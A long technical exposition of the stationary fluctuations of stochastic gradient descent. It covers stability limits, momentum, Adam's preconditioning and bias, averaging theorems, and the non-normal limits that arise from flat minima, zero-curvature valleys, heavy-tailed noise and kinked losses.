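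In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) define Batch Sharpness as the curvature of a mini-batch's loss along its own gradient, averaged over batches, with larger gradients weighted more heavily. In their image classifiers, Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there for a range of learning rates and batch sizes, while h_max settled lower, especially for small batches.

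In any stationary distribution on a quadratic loss, the average loss is the same before and after a step. The decrease η E|∇L|² therefore equals the increase (η²/2) E[gᵀHg], where g is the mini-batch gradient and H is the Hessian. This makes the ratio E[gᵀHg]/E|∇L|² equal to 2/η whatever the curvature, so a value of 2/η isn't sufficient evidence of instability by itself. Andreyev and Beneventano use this ratio to identify ordinary noise-driven fluctuations, which were present through most of training.

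To distinguish these fluctuations from instability, they raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size partway through training. This change should make the fluctuations grow to a new steady size if noise alone causes them, but should make the loss spike if the iterates are at the stability limit. The loss spiked only after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η. This is better evidence than the plateau, though it comes from small networks trained on subsets of standard image datasets.

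*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a similar plateau for batches of 100, 500 and 2,000 examples, with 2/η = 200, though the agreement is approximate. At B = 100, h_max was about 200, only slightly lower than the 208 for gradient descent. The batch sharpness was about 183, which is below h_max, whereas in Andreyev and Beneventano's experiments it was usually above.

For a network in this regime, the variance formula is unreliable in the steepest directions, where raising ηh from 1.9 to 1.95 doubles the predicted variance. Once the linear dynamics become unstable, the higher-order terms of the loss limit the fluctuations instead, often by moving the weights to a flatter region. The normal limit around a fixed minimum does not describe this motion. In a direction with 1% of the limiting curvature, ηh is 0.02, so the finite step size alone adds 1% to the variance.

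With small batches, SGD can reach its stability limit even when ηh_max is well below 2. At ηh_max = 0.5, the fixed-curvature formula predicts only 33% extra variance, but in one dimension the run is already at the limit if ω²/B = 3h². Judging whether the small-step covariance applies therefore requires knowing how curvature varies between examples, as well as the Hessian of the full loss.

### Momentum

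Momentum adds part of the previous step to the current one. In the heavy-ball form, which is common in deep-learning libraries, the update is

m_{k+1} = βm_k + g_k, θ_{k+1} = θ_k − ηm_{k+1},

with β between 0 and 1. Each gradient contributes to the current step and, with weights β, β², and so on, to all later ones. Its total effect is η/(1 − β) times the gradient, so the effective learning rate is η/(1 − β). Some implementations multiply g_k by 1 − β in the first equation. The total weight of each gradient is then one, and the effective learning rate is η itself.

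For the heavy-ball form and a fixed curvature h, the stationary variance is

v = ησ²(1 + β) / (B · (1 − β)h[2(1 + β) − ηh]).

At small η, the variance of the iterates with momentum β is ησ²/(2hB(1 − β)). With β = 0.9 and η unchanged, the variance and the average excess loss are both ten times larger than without momentum. Momentum makes the pull towards the minimum 10 times stronger, which makes the relaxation time ten times shorter. But it also multiplies the variance added by the noise by 100, because the noise in each gradient carries over into later steps.

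In *A Nonlinear Time-Series Theory for Constant-step SGD with Momentum*, Lee, Zummo and Wu (2026) prove the corresponding normal limit for smooth, strongly convex losses whose gradient noise may depend on the iterate. For a fixed β, as η goes to zero and the run becomes long enough, (θ_k − θ*)/√η approaches a normal distribution with covariance Σ/((1 − β)B). To leading order, the iterates have the same covariance as those of plain SGD at learning rate η/(1 − β).

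The reason becomes clear from the shifted position φ_k = θ_k − βηm_k/(1 − β). Substituting the heavy-ball update gives

φ_{k+1} = φ_k − (η/(1 − β)) g_k.

This is a plain SGD step at the effective learning rate, except that g_k is the gradient at θ_k instead of φ_k. θ_k and φ_k differ by an amount of order η, which is negligible next to fluctuations of order √η. The argument only works if β stays fixed. If β approaches one as η falls, the difference may no longer be negligible, and Lee and colleagues leave that case open.

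#### Large and small batches

The equivalence no longer holds at larger learning rates. For h = 10, η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the effective learning rate is 0.1. Plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 has twice the small-step variance, but with momentum the variance is less than 3% above the small-step value. If every batch has the same curvature, momentum also raises the stability limit on η from 2/h to 2(1 + β)/h. Liu and colleagues simulated ηh = 2.75, where plain SGD diverges, and found that momentum kept the variance finite for β above 0.375, as the formula predicts.

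Varying curvature can reverse this advantage. The formula of Lee and colleagues, with B written out, is

v = ησ²(1 + β) / (B{2h(1 − β²) − η[(1 − β)h² + (1 + β)ω²/B]}).

Setting β = 0 recovers the earlier result for random curvature, and setting ω = 0 recovers the heavy-ball formula. The stability limit is the learning rate at which the denominator reaches zero. For the regression example with h = 1 and ω² = 2, it takes these values:

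| Batch size | Limit on η without momentum | Limit on η with β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 1.88 | 1.74 |
| 128 | 1.97 | 2.93 |
| Very large | 2 | 3.80 |

Momentum lowers the limit on the learning rate for batches of fewer than 38 examples and raises it for larger ones. When the variation in curvature dominates, stability depends only on the effective rate η/(1 − β), so the limit is 1 − β times the limit for plain SGD. When this variation is negligible, the limit is 1 + β times the limit for plain SGD.

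Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found the same two regimes in networks trained on CIFAR-10 images. Batch Sharpness levelled off near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and near 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. With η = 0.005 and β = 0.9, these levels are 40 and 760, compared with 400 for plain SGD. On their subset of 8,000 images, the small-batch regime covered batches of at most 16 examples, and the transition between the regimes was wide. Abruptly raising η or reducing B again produced loss spikes.

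With a batch size of four, momentum with η = 0.001 and β = 0.9 led to about the same h_max as plain SGD with η = 0.01. But the weights followed different paths, so the effective learning rate predicts the stability level but not the course of training. For momentum, Andreyev and colleagues treat Batch Sharpness as an empirical indicator because they have not proved that exceeding the plateau causes instability. All their experiments used squared loss and fairly simple image tasks.

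#### Faster forgetting, larger fluctuations

On a noiseless quadratic with condition number κ, well-tuned momentum reduces the number of steps needed for the starting point's influence to fade from order κ to order √κ. Lee and colleagues show that this speed-up can be lost when curvature varies between batches. In their model, all batches share the same curvature directions and differ only in their curvatures. Let ν be the variance of the batch curvature in the steepest direction, divided by its squared mean. No stable choice of η and β can reduce the starting point's influence by more than a fraction 4/(νκ + 2) per step. The full speed-up therefore requires ν to be of order 1/√κ or smaller.

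For κ = 10,000 and ν = 0.0625, the bound is 0.0064 per step, below the accelerated rate of about 0.01. In one of their examples, a regression that samples single coordinates, a batch of at least 16(d − 1)√κ is sufficient for acceleration. For d = 100 and κ = 10,000, this is 158,400 examples per step, so taking fewer steps may not reduce total computation. The tuning also uses β = 0.98, which makes the small-step variance 50 times larger than without momentum at the same η.

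### A fixed preconditioner

Adaptive methods multiply the gradient by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, which usually gives each parameter its own learning rate. If P is fixed, symmetric and positive definite, the error follows

e_{k+1} = (I − ηPH)e_k − ηPξ_k.

Setting the covariance equal before and after a step, as for plain SGD, gives

PHV + VHP = (η/B)PCP + ηPHVHP.

Liu and colleagues derive the more general equation that includes momentum. For small η the last term is negligible, leaving a Lyapunov equation with PH in place of H and PCP in place of C. Multiplying it by P⁻¹ and taking the trace gives an average excess loss of (η/4B) tr(PC), so the Hessian cancels again.

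Two special cases show how P changes the shape. If C = H, the solution is V = (η/2B)P, so the iterates spread furthest along the parameters with the largest individual learning rates. If P = H⁻¹, as in Newton's method, the exact solution is

V = η/(B(2 − η)) · H⁻¹CH⁻¹.

The last iterate then has the same shape of covariance as an average of plain SGD iterates, the sandwich covariance.

### Adam and batch size

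Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, estimates a diagonal preconditioner during training. For each parameter it keeps running averages of the gradient and of the squared gradient,

m_k = β₁m_{k−1} + (1 − β₁)g_k, u_k = β₂u_{k−1} + (1 − β₂)g_k²,

and then subtracts ηm_k/(ε + √u_k) from the parameter. (A correction for the zero starting values fades over time.) Common settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The factor 1 − β₁ means that Adam's momentum doesn't change the leading covariance. The denominator, however, can itself depend on the batch size.

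Near a minimum with persistent noise, the squared mini-batch gradient averages about σ²/B. If this is much larger than ε², the preconditioner is approximately √B/σ. Inserting it into the one-dimensional variance formula gives

v ≈ (η√B/σ) · σ²/(2hB) = ησ/(2h√B).

With Adam, the variance is proportional to η/√B instead of η/B, so quadrupling the batch size only halves it. A larger batch reduces the noise, but it also reduces the denominator in Adam's update, which makes the steps larger. The effective learning rate η√B/σ therefore rises with B, until the small-step approximation fails and the gradient itself contributes to the denominator.

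If ε is much larger than σ/√B, the denominator is constant and the usual dependence on η/B returns. In a third case, the noise vanishes at the minimum. Liu and colleagues, in their analysis of Adam without momentum, assume that the batch noise has variance ch²v, so that it shrinks with the distance from the minimum. The denominator is then √((1 + c)h²v), and in one dimension the balance v = v − 2η√v/√(1 + c) + η² gives v = η²(1 + c)/4. Plain SGD would converge to the minimum here if η were small enough, but Adam keeps moving because its denominator shrinks along with the gradient.

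| What dominates Adam's denominator | Stationary variance in one dimension |
|---|---|
| The constant ε | ησ²/(2hεB) |
| Persistent gradient noise | ησ/(2h√B) |
| Gradients that vanish at the minimum | η²(1 + c)/4, with c proportional to 1/B |

The first two rows treat Adam's denominator as fixed. With normally distributed gradient noise, it fluctuates by about 1.6% at β₂ = 0.999 but by about 11% at β₂ = 0.95, another common setting. The third row holds only for the special form of the noise, and in many dimensions Liu and colleagues also replace Adam's diagonal denominator with a full matrix.

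### Adam's limit point need not be the minimum

The current gradient enters both the numerator and the denominator of Adam's step. A rare large gradient increases the denominator, so it moves the parameter less per unit of gradient than frequent small gradients do. If the noise is skewed, the average Adam step at θ* is therefore not zero, even though the average gradient there is zero.

Minimising the average of (θ − x)² estimates the mean of data x that equal 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At the true mean, 0.1, the gradient is −1.8 for one example in ten and 0.2 for the other nine, so the average gradient is zero. Adam gives the rare gradient too little weight, so θ drifts towards 0.

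*Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for squared-distance losses and data that take two values. With learning rates that decrease to zero at a suitable pace, Adam converges to the minimum for every batch size if and only if the data distribution is symmetric. If the two values are distinct and both occur, symmetry means that they are equally likely. Plain SGD does not need this symmetry to converge to the minimum.

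Their second theorem covers general smooth, strongly convex losses with bounded data, provided that Adam's iterates stay bounded. For sufficiently large batches, the part of the error that remains as the learning rate goes to zero is at most of order (1 − β₂)/B. A first-order expansion of the denominator gives the same scaling in one dimension:

|offset| ≈ [(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁β₂)] · |s|σ/(2hB),

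where s is the skewness of a single example's gradient and ε is negligible. For σ = h = B = 1, s = 2 and β₁ = 0.9, the offset is about 0.001 at β₂ = 0.999 and 0.034 at β₂ = 0.95. The standard deviation of the last iterate at η = 0.001 is about 0.022. The offset is thus negligible at the first setting but larger than the fluctuations at the second. The stationary bias of plain SGD vanishes as η goes to zero, but this offset does not.

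### Averages of Adam's iterates

Averaging largely removes the effect of a fixed preconditioner. Adding up n updates on a quadratic loss gives

θ_n − θ_0 = −ηP[H(e_0 + … + e_{n−1}) + (ξ_0 + … + ξ_{n−1})].

The left side stays bounded in probability while the sums on the right grow, so after division by n the bracket must be close to zero. The average error is then approximately −H⁻¹ times the average noise. P has cancelled, so the sandwich covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹/B applies for any preconditioner. The same argument works for heavy-ball momentum when the curvature is fixed. When the curvature varies, Lee and colleagues find that the variance of the average grows with the variance of the iterates, and so depends on η and β.

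Adam is harder to analyze because its denominator changes during training. An and Huo (2026), in *A Polyak–Ruppert Central Limit Theorem for SA-Adam with Momentum*, study a variant in which β₁ and β₂ approach one as the learning rate falls. For strongly convex losses, and under further conditions that control the iterates and gradients, the average of the iterates is asymptotically normal around θ* with exactly the sandwich covariance, even if the denominator does not converge. This is consistent with the offset being of order (1 − β₂)/B, which disappears as β₂ approaches one.

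An and Huo do not cover Adam with constant β₁ and β₂, and they describe that case as open. Dereich and Jentzen (2026), in *Central limit theorem for the averaged Adam optimizer*, prove a limit theorem for it, with a learning rate that still decreases to zero. They define the Adam vector field as the average step that Adam would take if θ stayed fixed while the running averages settled. Suppose the iterates converge to a stable zero θ† of this field. Then √n times the deviation of the average from θ† approaches a normal distribution with covariance

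J⁻¹Γ(J⁻¹)ᵀ,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the field at θ†, and Γ is a noise covariance that accounts for the memory in both running averages.

The centre θ† need not be the minimum, so averaging over more iterates can reduce the random error without removing the offset. In the example with an offset of 0.001, the random error of the average falls to that size after about a million iterates, and after that the offset is the larger error. Averaging the whole run may also not help neural networks. Dereich and Jentzen report that in earlier simulations it reduced the error on strongly convex problems but not in deep-network training, where averaging only recent iterates, such as the last 1,000, often did help.

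Neither theorem covers Adam at a constant learning rate. Its iterates then keep fluctuating, and the natural counterpart of (η/B)Σ would be a stationary covariance. The formulas in the table of denominators are approximations for this case, and no limit theorem supports them.

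## When is the limit not normal?

The normal limit depends on positive curvature at the minimum, gradient noise with finite variance, and a nearly linear gradient where the iterates fluctuate. If one of these conditions fails, the fluctuations may scale with a different power of the learning rate η, have much heavier tails, or never reach a stationary distribution.

### Minima flatter than quadratic

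Suppose that a one-dimensional loss is L(x) = |x|^m/m near its minimum at zero, with m > 2. The curvature at the minimum is then zero, and the gradient has size |x|^(m−1), so it pulls only weakly on iterates that are already close. In the stationary distribution, E[x²] is the same before and after an update. Squaring the update and taking averages gives, to leading order,

2η E|x|^m = η²σ²/B, and therefore E|x|^m = ησ²/(2B).

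A typical |x| is thus of order (η/B)^(1/m). For m = 4, halving the spread requires a learning rate 16 times smaller. With η = 10⁻⁴ and σ = B = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.069, compared with 0.007 for the loss x²/2. The average excess loss is ησ²/(2mB), which is still proportional to η/B, so its scaling with the learning rate cannot be used to detect that the minimum is unusually flat.

The shape of the distribution follows from the continuous-time approximation

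dx = −L′(x)dt + σ√(η/B) dW.

In one dimension, a stationary density must balance the flow of probability toward the minimum against the spreading due to noise, which gives a density proportional to exp(−2B·L(x)/(ησ²)). For L(x) = x⁴/4 this is

exp(−Bx⁴/(2ησ²)).

The distribution has a broader peak and thinner tails than a normal distribution. Its kurtosis (the average fourth power of the deviation, divided by the squared variance) is 2.2 instead of 3. About 5 iterates in a million lie more than three standard deviations from the minimum, compared with 2,700 in a million for a normal distribution.

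Zhang and colleagues proved this kind of limit in any number of dimensions. They assume a convex loss whose curvature near the minimum grows like |x|^(m−2) in every direction, and which rises at least linearly far away. The noise may be correlated over time but must not vanish at the minimum, and there are further conditions on how it varies with the iterate. The stationary iterate divided by η^(1/m) then converges in distribution to the stationary law of

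dY = −g₀(Y)dt + D^(1/2) dW,

where g₀ is the leading term of the gradient near the minimum. For independent batches, D is C/B. At m = 2 this is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and the limit is normal. For larger m it generally isn't. Wang and colleagues had earlier obtained a one-dimensional version that depended on two conjectures.

Such minima occur in ordinary statistics. For example, when SGD estimates a median, the loss is flatter than quadratic at its minimum if the data's density is zero there. Zhang and colleagues took the distribution function ½ + ½·sign(x)|x|³ on [−1, 1], for which m = 4, and used two observations per update. They computed the stationary distribution exactly and found that, with the iterates divided by η^(1/4), it approached the predicted density, proportional to exp(−2z⁴). The loss of a single observation has a kink, so their theorem does not strictly cover this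 example.

Flat minima also slow the approach to the stationary distribution. At a distance η^(1/m) from the minimum, the curvature is of order η^((m−2)/m), which suggests a relaxation time of about η^(−(2−2/m)) steps. At η = 0.01, this is about 1,000 steps for m = 4, compared with 100 for m = 2. The theorem guarantees only that the distance to the stationary distribution shrinks by a factor 1 − cη^(m−1) per step, which would allow a relaxation time of a million steps or more for m = 4.

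#### Small but positive curvature

A loss such as εx²/2 + x⁴/4 has a normal limit for every ε > 0, but the limit may be accurate only at very small learning rates. The quadratic approximation predicts E[x²] = ησ²/(2εB). When x² is this size, the cubic part of the gradient is small relative to the linear part only if η/B is well below 2ε²/σ², which is 2 × 10⁻⁴ for ε = 0.01 and σ = 1. At larger values of η/B, the density looks more like exp(−cx⁴), with c > 0, than a normal density.

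If the loss is a sum of separate functions of each coordinate, each coordinate has its own scale η^(1/m), where m is the exponent of its term. For x²/2 + y⁴/4, x is approximately normal with a width of order √η, while y has the quartic density and a width of order η^(1/4). The flattest coordinates therefore account for most of the distance to the minimum.

### Directions with no curvature at all

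In overparameterised networks, the minima often form connected curves and surfaces. Dereich and Kassing (2019), in *Central limit theorems for stochastic gradient descent with averaging for stable manifolds*, give the example of networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by a positive number and dividing those out of it by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, so the loss is constant along a curve of parameters.

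In a direction of zero curvature, the early random-walk phase never ends. If the batches are independent and the noise has constant variance σ² per example, the variance after k steps is

kη²σ²/B.

SGD has no stationary distribution along a direction of zero curvature. For η = 0.01, B = 32 and σ = 1, the standard deviation of the iterates along that direction is 0.18 after 10,000 steps and 1.8 after a million. In a direction of curvature 1, it would level off at 0.0125.

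Some flat directions have no gradient noise. Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the loss of every example unchanged, so no example's gradient has a component along the curve that rescaling traces, and to first order in η the iterate does not move along it. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, the iterate never moves in directions perpendicular to all the inputs. A random walk along a flat direction requires individual examples to have nonzero gradients along it that average to zero. Even then, reshuffling makes the noise nearly cancel over each epoch, which largely suppresses the walk.

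Weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a fraction ηλ per step, provides a weak restoring force. For η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, the relaxation time is about 33,000 steps, so even if a stationary distribution exists, reaching it may take much of a training run.

#### When the noise vanishes along the valley

If the model fits every example perfectly, C = 0 at every point of the valley of minima. Below the stability limit, the iterate can then converge to a single point and stop fluctuating. In one direction across the valley, the error after k steps is

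e_k = e_0 · (1 − ηa_1)(1 − ηa_2)…(1 − ηa_k),

where a_i is the curvature of batch i. The logarithm of |e_k| is a sum of independent terms, so for large k this logarithm is approximately normal. The error itself is far from normal, and dividing it by √(η/B) doesn't help. Different runs also end at different points of the valley, depending on their starting points and batches.

#### Motion in trained networks

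*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) resumed the training of networks whose performance had converged, and tracked their distance from the starting checkpoint. The weights kept moving in all the architectures tested, and the squared distance grew like a power k^c of the number of steps k. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) also found power laws, which changed during training. According to the thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), one 2017 experiment found that the distance grew like the square root of time, as in a random walk, while another found only logarithmic growth.

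The exponent c can differ from 1 even when the noise is ordinary. In a direction with stationary variance v, the expected squared displacement is 2v(1 − e^(−ηhk)), which first grows linearly and then levels off. The sum over many directions with different curvatures can grow more slowly than linearly, and a steady drift adds a term proportional to k². The displacement curve shows that the network as a whole has not reached a stationary distribution, but steep directions may have.

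#### A limit theorem for valleys

Dereich and Kassing proved that part of the normal theory still holds when the minima form a smooth surface and the loss has positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to it. Their theorem covers averages of iterates at learning rates proportional to k^(−a), for runs that converge to a point on the surface. They compare the average with the nearest minimum, because the average's position along the surface can fluctuate more. Given the limit point, √n times this difference approaches a normal distribution with the sandwich covariance, computed only in the perpendicular directions. The limit point is random, so the distribution over many runs is a mixture of normal distributions with different covariances.

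The theorem typically requires a > 3/4, whereas a > 1/2 is enough for an isolated minimum. A rough calculation explains the difference. After n steps, the remaining motion along the surface has variance of order n^(1−2a). Averaging points on a curved surface gives a point slightly off it, at a distance proportional to this variance. The distance is negligible compared with 1/√n only if 2a − 1 > 1/2, or a > 3/4. At a constant learning rate, the motion along the surface never dies out, so the theorem does not apply.

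### Noise that grows with distance

The convergence proofs replace the noise at θ_k with the noise at θ*. At a fixed learning rate, this can hide extreme excursions. Near a minimum at zero, mini-batch SGD in one dimension follows

x ← (1 − ηa)x + ηb,

where a is the curvature of the current batch and b is the part of the noise that does not depend on x. When |x| is large, b hardly matters, and the update multiplies x by 1 − ηa. If ηa is sometimes above 2 or below 0, some batches push the iterate further away. A long run of such batches is exponentially unlikely, but it also moves the iterate exponentially far, and together these two effects produce a power law.

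To find the exponent, suppose that P(|x| > t) ≈ c·t^(−α) for large t. After one update, the probability is c·t^(−α) · E|1 − ηa|^α. A stationary distribution must keep it the same, so

E|1 − ηa|^α = 1.

The tail index α is the positive solution of this equation, and a smaller α means heavier tails. For example, if ηa is 3 for one batch in ten and 0.5 for the others, then 0.1 · 2^α + 0.9 · 2^(−α) = 1, which gives α = log₂9 ≈ 3.2. If ηa is 3 for one batch in five instead, α falls to 2 and the variance becomes infinite. Both a and b are bounded in each case.

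Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, proved this for linear regression with fresh data in any number of dimensions. If the d inputs are independent and normal with variance s², the stationary variance is infinite once η reaches

η_crit = 2B/(s²(d + B + 1)).

For s = 1, this is the stability limit found earlier for the same regression problem. A stationary distribution still exists for a range of learning rates above it, and for α > 1 the iterates converge to it exponentially fast in Wasserstein distance. With d = B = s = 1, the equation for α gives:

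| Learning rate η | Tail index α | Stationary distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 6 | finite variance |
| 0.38 | 4 | finite variance, infinite fourth moment |
| 0.67 | 2 | variance just becomes infinite |
| 2.4 | 0 | ceases to exist |

The tail index α rises without bound as η falls, so power-law tails at every fixed η are compatible with a normal limit as η → 0. The extreme tail keeps its power law, but it moves farther out and its probability vanishes in the limit. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues also proved that, for normal inputs, the tail index rises with batch size and falls with dimension, and that it falls with curvature when α ≥ 1.

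A continuous-time approximation shows the transition. If a and b are uncorrelated, a has mean h, and single examples have curvature variance ω² and noise variance σ², the noise variance at x is (σ² + ω²x²)/B. The stationary density is then a rescaled Student's t distribution with

1 + 2hB/(ηω²) degrees of freedom.

For h = 1, ω² = 2, η = 0.01 and B = 32, this is about 3,200, and the distribution is practically normal. A smaller η or a larger B brings it closer to normal. The approximation is better near the centre than in the far tail, whose shape depends on whether |1 − ηa| can exceed 1.

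Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, emphasise this last condition. If no batch expands the error and b has light tails, the stationary tails are light too. In regression with bounded inputs, no batch expands the error when the learning rate is small. If the inputs can take any value, as normal inputs can, regression has heavy tails at every learning rate. Hodgkinson and Mahoney also extend the argument to a class of nonlinear problems, where the tail lies between two power laws.

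#### What an average of the iterates does

When α > 2, the iterates have finite variance, and the sum of K iterates, minus its mean, is approximately normal after division by √K. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues show that for α between 1 and 2, the divisor is K^(1/α) instead and the limit is a stable law. Stable laws are the possible limits of rescaled sums of independent variables. The normal distribution is the stable law with α = 2, and all the others have power-law tails and infinite variance. At α = 1.5, the error of an average shrinks like K^(−1/3), so making it ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many iterates.

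In this regression problem, the variance is finite after any finite number of steps from a fixed start. For α > 1, the moment of order α grows at most like k^α over k steps. An infinite variance in the limit therefore appears in simulations as a variance that keeps growing with the length of the run and depends on a few extreme runs.

### Gradient noise with infinite variance

Power-law iterates can also come from gradients that are already heavy-tailed. If b itself has a tail index below 2, its variance is infinite, C does not exist, and the Lyapunov equation is meaningless. The linear recursion still has a stationary distribution. Let the noise of one example follow a symmetric stable law with index α between 1 and 2 and scale s, which plays the role of a standard deviation. The scales of independent stable variables add after raising them to the power α. Summing the fading noise terms,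 for small ηh, gives a stable law for the iterates with scale

s · (η/B)^(1−1/α) / (αh)^(1/α).

The ratio η/B still sets the width, but with a smaller exponent, which is 1/3 at α = 1.5 compared with 1/2 for the normal law. The tail index is the same for every η and B because an average of stable variables is again stable. Heavy tails caused by varying curvature differ mainly in that they become lighter as η/B falls.

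### How heavy are the tails in real networks?

The hypothesis of infinite-variance noise goes back to *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban, 2019). Several papers from 2026 report similar indications in language models:

- *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimated separate tail indices for the weight matrices of a 287-million-parameter model. The indices were near 2 for the attention matrices but between about 1.18 and 1.27 for the matrices that project back down in the feed-forward blocks.
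- *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) trained a model with 70 million parameters on 1.4 billion tokens and found noise consistent with an index of about 1.5.
- *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) plotted the noise of randomly chosen coordinates in a small GPT model, and it had heavier tails than a normal distribution.

The estimates are hard to interpret because the measurements are often different coordinates of the same gradient, which are neither independent nor equally noisy. The estimator in the 2019 paper, which the sign-based study also uses, divides the measurements into groups of K and compares the typical size of a group's sum with that of a single measurement. For independent draws from a stable law, the sum is larger by a factor of K^(1/α), which is √K in the normal case. But if normal coordinates have pairwise correlations of 0.1 and K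 = 100, their sum is typically 33 times as large as a single coordinate instead of 10 times, and the estimator gives α ≈ 1.3 instead of 2. An estimate below 2 from pooled coordinates is therefore weak evidence of infinite variance. The Muon complexity paper, which also pools coordinates, calls its index descriptive.

Plots of single coordinates avoid this problem, but they can't distinguish an infinite variance from a large finite one. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the same limitation. It measured gradient errors for batches of four examples and compared their sizes with draws from a fitted model whose second moment is infinite. The two datasets supplied only 1,239 and 420 batches per checkpoint, and the comparison kept only draws in the same range as the data, which removes the part of the tail that makes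 the moment infinite.

Wu and colleagues argue that the variance is finite. They show that for a network with standard activation functions and fixed weights, the gradient has finite variance if the data have finite fourth moments. For a finite training set this is automatic, since only finitely many gradients are possible. They attribute the apparent heavy tails to small batches. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the largest difference between the distribution function of the rescaled batch noise and the normal one by

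A · √(κ/B),

where κ is the kurtosis of a single example's gradient and A is a constant below 0.5. A stable law with infinite variance would not predict the increase in normality with batch size that they observed.

But convergence can be slow. With κ = 100, the bound guarantees an error below 0.05 only for batches of about 10,000 examples. Wu and colleagues cite Panigrahi and colleagues (2019), who found normal noise at batch sizes above 500.

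The iterates can be close to normal even when the batch noise is visibly non-normal, because each iterate averages over many batches. In the linear recursion with constant curvature, the excess kurtosis of the iterate (its kurtosis minus 3) is approximately ηh/B times that of a single example's gradient. If the gradient's excess kurtosis is 1,000, with ηh = 0.01 and B = 32, the iterate's is about 0.3. Rare large gradients therefore matter most for small batches and in directions of high curvature.

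#### Measurements of the weights

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues tested their explanation, that varying curvature causes heavy tails, on the iterates. They ran SGD on linear regression with 100 inputs, 1,600 times at each setting, with η from 0.02 to 0.2 and B from 1 to 20. The estimated tail index fell as η rose or B fell, and dropped below 1 at the largest η/B. This fits the theory for fresh data, where η_crit is 0.0196 for B = 1, just below the lowest tested rate, and 0.33 for B = 20, above the highest. With RMSProp, which divides each gradient coordinate by a running estimate of its size, most estimates stayed near 2.

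They could not repeat network training thousands of times, so they treated the weights within a layer as independent draws from one distribution. In every layer of the small fully connected networks, the estimated tail index fell as η/B rose. In an 11-layer convolutional network, the pattern was clear in most layers, but several had an index near 2. These batches contained at most 10 examples. The method measures how much the weights of one run differ from each other, whereas the stationary distribution describes how a single weight varies between runs. The experiments therefore show that η/B affects the spread of weights within a layer, but they are only indirect evidence for power-law fluctuations around a minimum.

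### Losses with kinks

SGD iterates can still have a normal limit when the loss has kinks, if averaging over the data smooths them out, as in quantile estimation. For that problem, Wei and colleagues require the density to be smooth and positive near the quantile, but they impose no condition on the tails of the data. Their simulations include the Cauchy distribution, which has neither a mean nor a variance. The fluctuations are still approximately normal because the gradient is bounded however extreme the observation.

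The proof by Wei and colleagues covers only rational quantile levels. For τ = p/q in lowest terms, the iterates lie on a grid with spacing η/q and cycle through q parts of it, so from a fixed starting point they do not strictly converge to the stationary distribution. The spacing is much smaller than the fluctuations, which are of order √η, so the grid doesn't affect the normal limit. For irrational levels, the iterate never returns to an earlier value, and Wei and colleagues conjecture that a stationary distribution exists.

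The limit changes if the average loss itself has a kink at the minimum, as when an absolute-value penalty holds a weight at zero. Let L(x) = c|x|, and let the noise ξ have the same distribution everywhere. Dividing the update by η gives, for y = x/η,

y ← y − c·sign(y) − ξ.

The learning rate has cancelled out, so the stationary distribution of x/η is the same at every η, and the spread of x is proportional to η instead of √η. The shape of the stationary distribution depends on the full distribution of the noise. It approaches a simple form only if the noise is much larger than c. That form is the two-sided exponential density, proportional to exp(−2Bc|x|/(ησ²)).

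A milder kink leaves the gradient continuous but gives the two sides of the minimum different curvatures. The scale is still √η, but the limit joins halves of two different normal distributions. If the curvature on the right is four times that on the left, the iterates spend two thirds of their time on the left. Their mean lies to the left of the minimum by 0.8 times the standard deviation of the normal distribution that forms the right half. This shift is of order √η, the same as the scale, so it remains in the limit. For a smooth loss, the shift is of order η and vanishes in the limit. Zhang and colleagues mention a related result for nonsmooth algorithms, with the usual √η scale and a limit that need not be normal.

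### How the failures would show in a network

One way to tell these cases apart is to start many runs from the same checkpoint with different batches and record their positions along fixed directions. Repeating this at a lower learning rate shows how the distribution of positions scales with the learning rate. The table assumes that each run lasts long enough for the distribution along the measured direction to become stationary.

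| Cause | Spread after a fourfold cut in η | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal limit) | 1/2 | kurtosis near 3 |
| Quartic minimum | 0.71 | kurtosis near 2.2 |
| Zero curvature with independent noise | never settles | variance grows in proportion to k |
| Noise that vanishes at the minimum | zero at both rates | loss keeps falling towards its minimum |
| Noise that grows with distance | 1/2 or less | tails become lighter as η falls or B rises |
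| Gradient noise with α = 1.5 | 0.63 | same tail index at every η and B |
| Kink in the average loss | 1/4 | same shape at every η |
| Different curvature on each side | 1/2 | skewness that does not fade as η falls |

Very low curvature is probably the most common of these problems in large networks. It affects many directions, and the relaxation times can exceed the length of training. Vanishing noise matters for classifiers trained until they fit every example. It matters much less for language models that see most of their data only once, because their loss stays well above zero.

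Heavy tails from varying curvature are most likely with small batches and learning rates near the stability limit. The first condition holds for fine-tuning with a few examples per batch but not for pretraining with large batches. The evidence for infinite gradient variance is weak, though rare large gradients can make the variance slow to estimate. ReLU kinks are probably a minor problem, because each example contributes only a small part of the average loss and different examples have kinks in different places. Exactly quartic minima may be rare, but a direction with slight positive curvature can behave like one at practical learning rates. The spread along that direction would then shrink more slowly than √η until η is very small.

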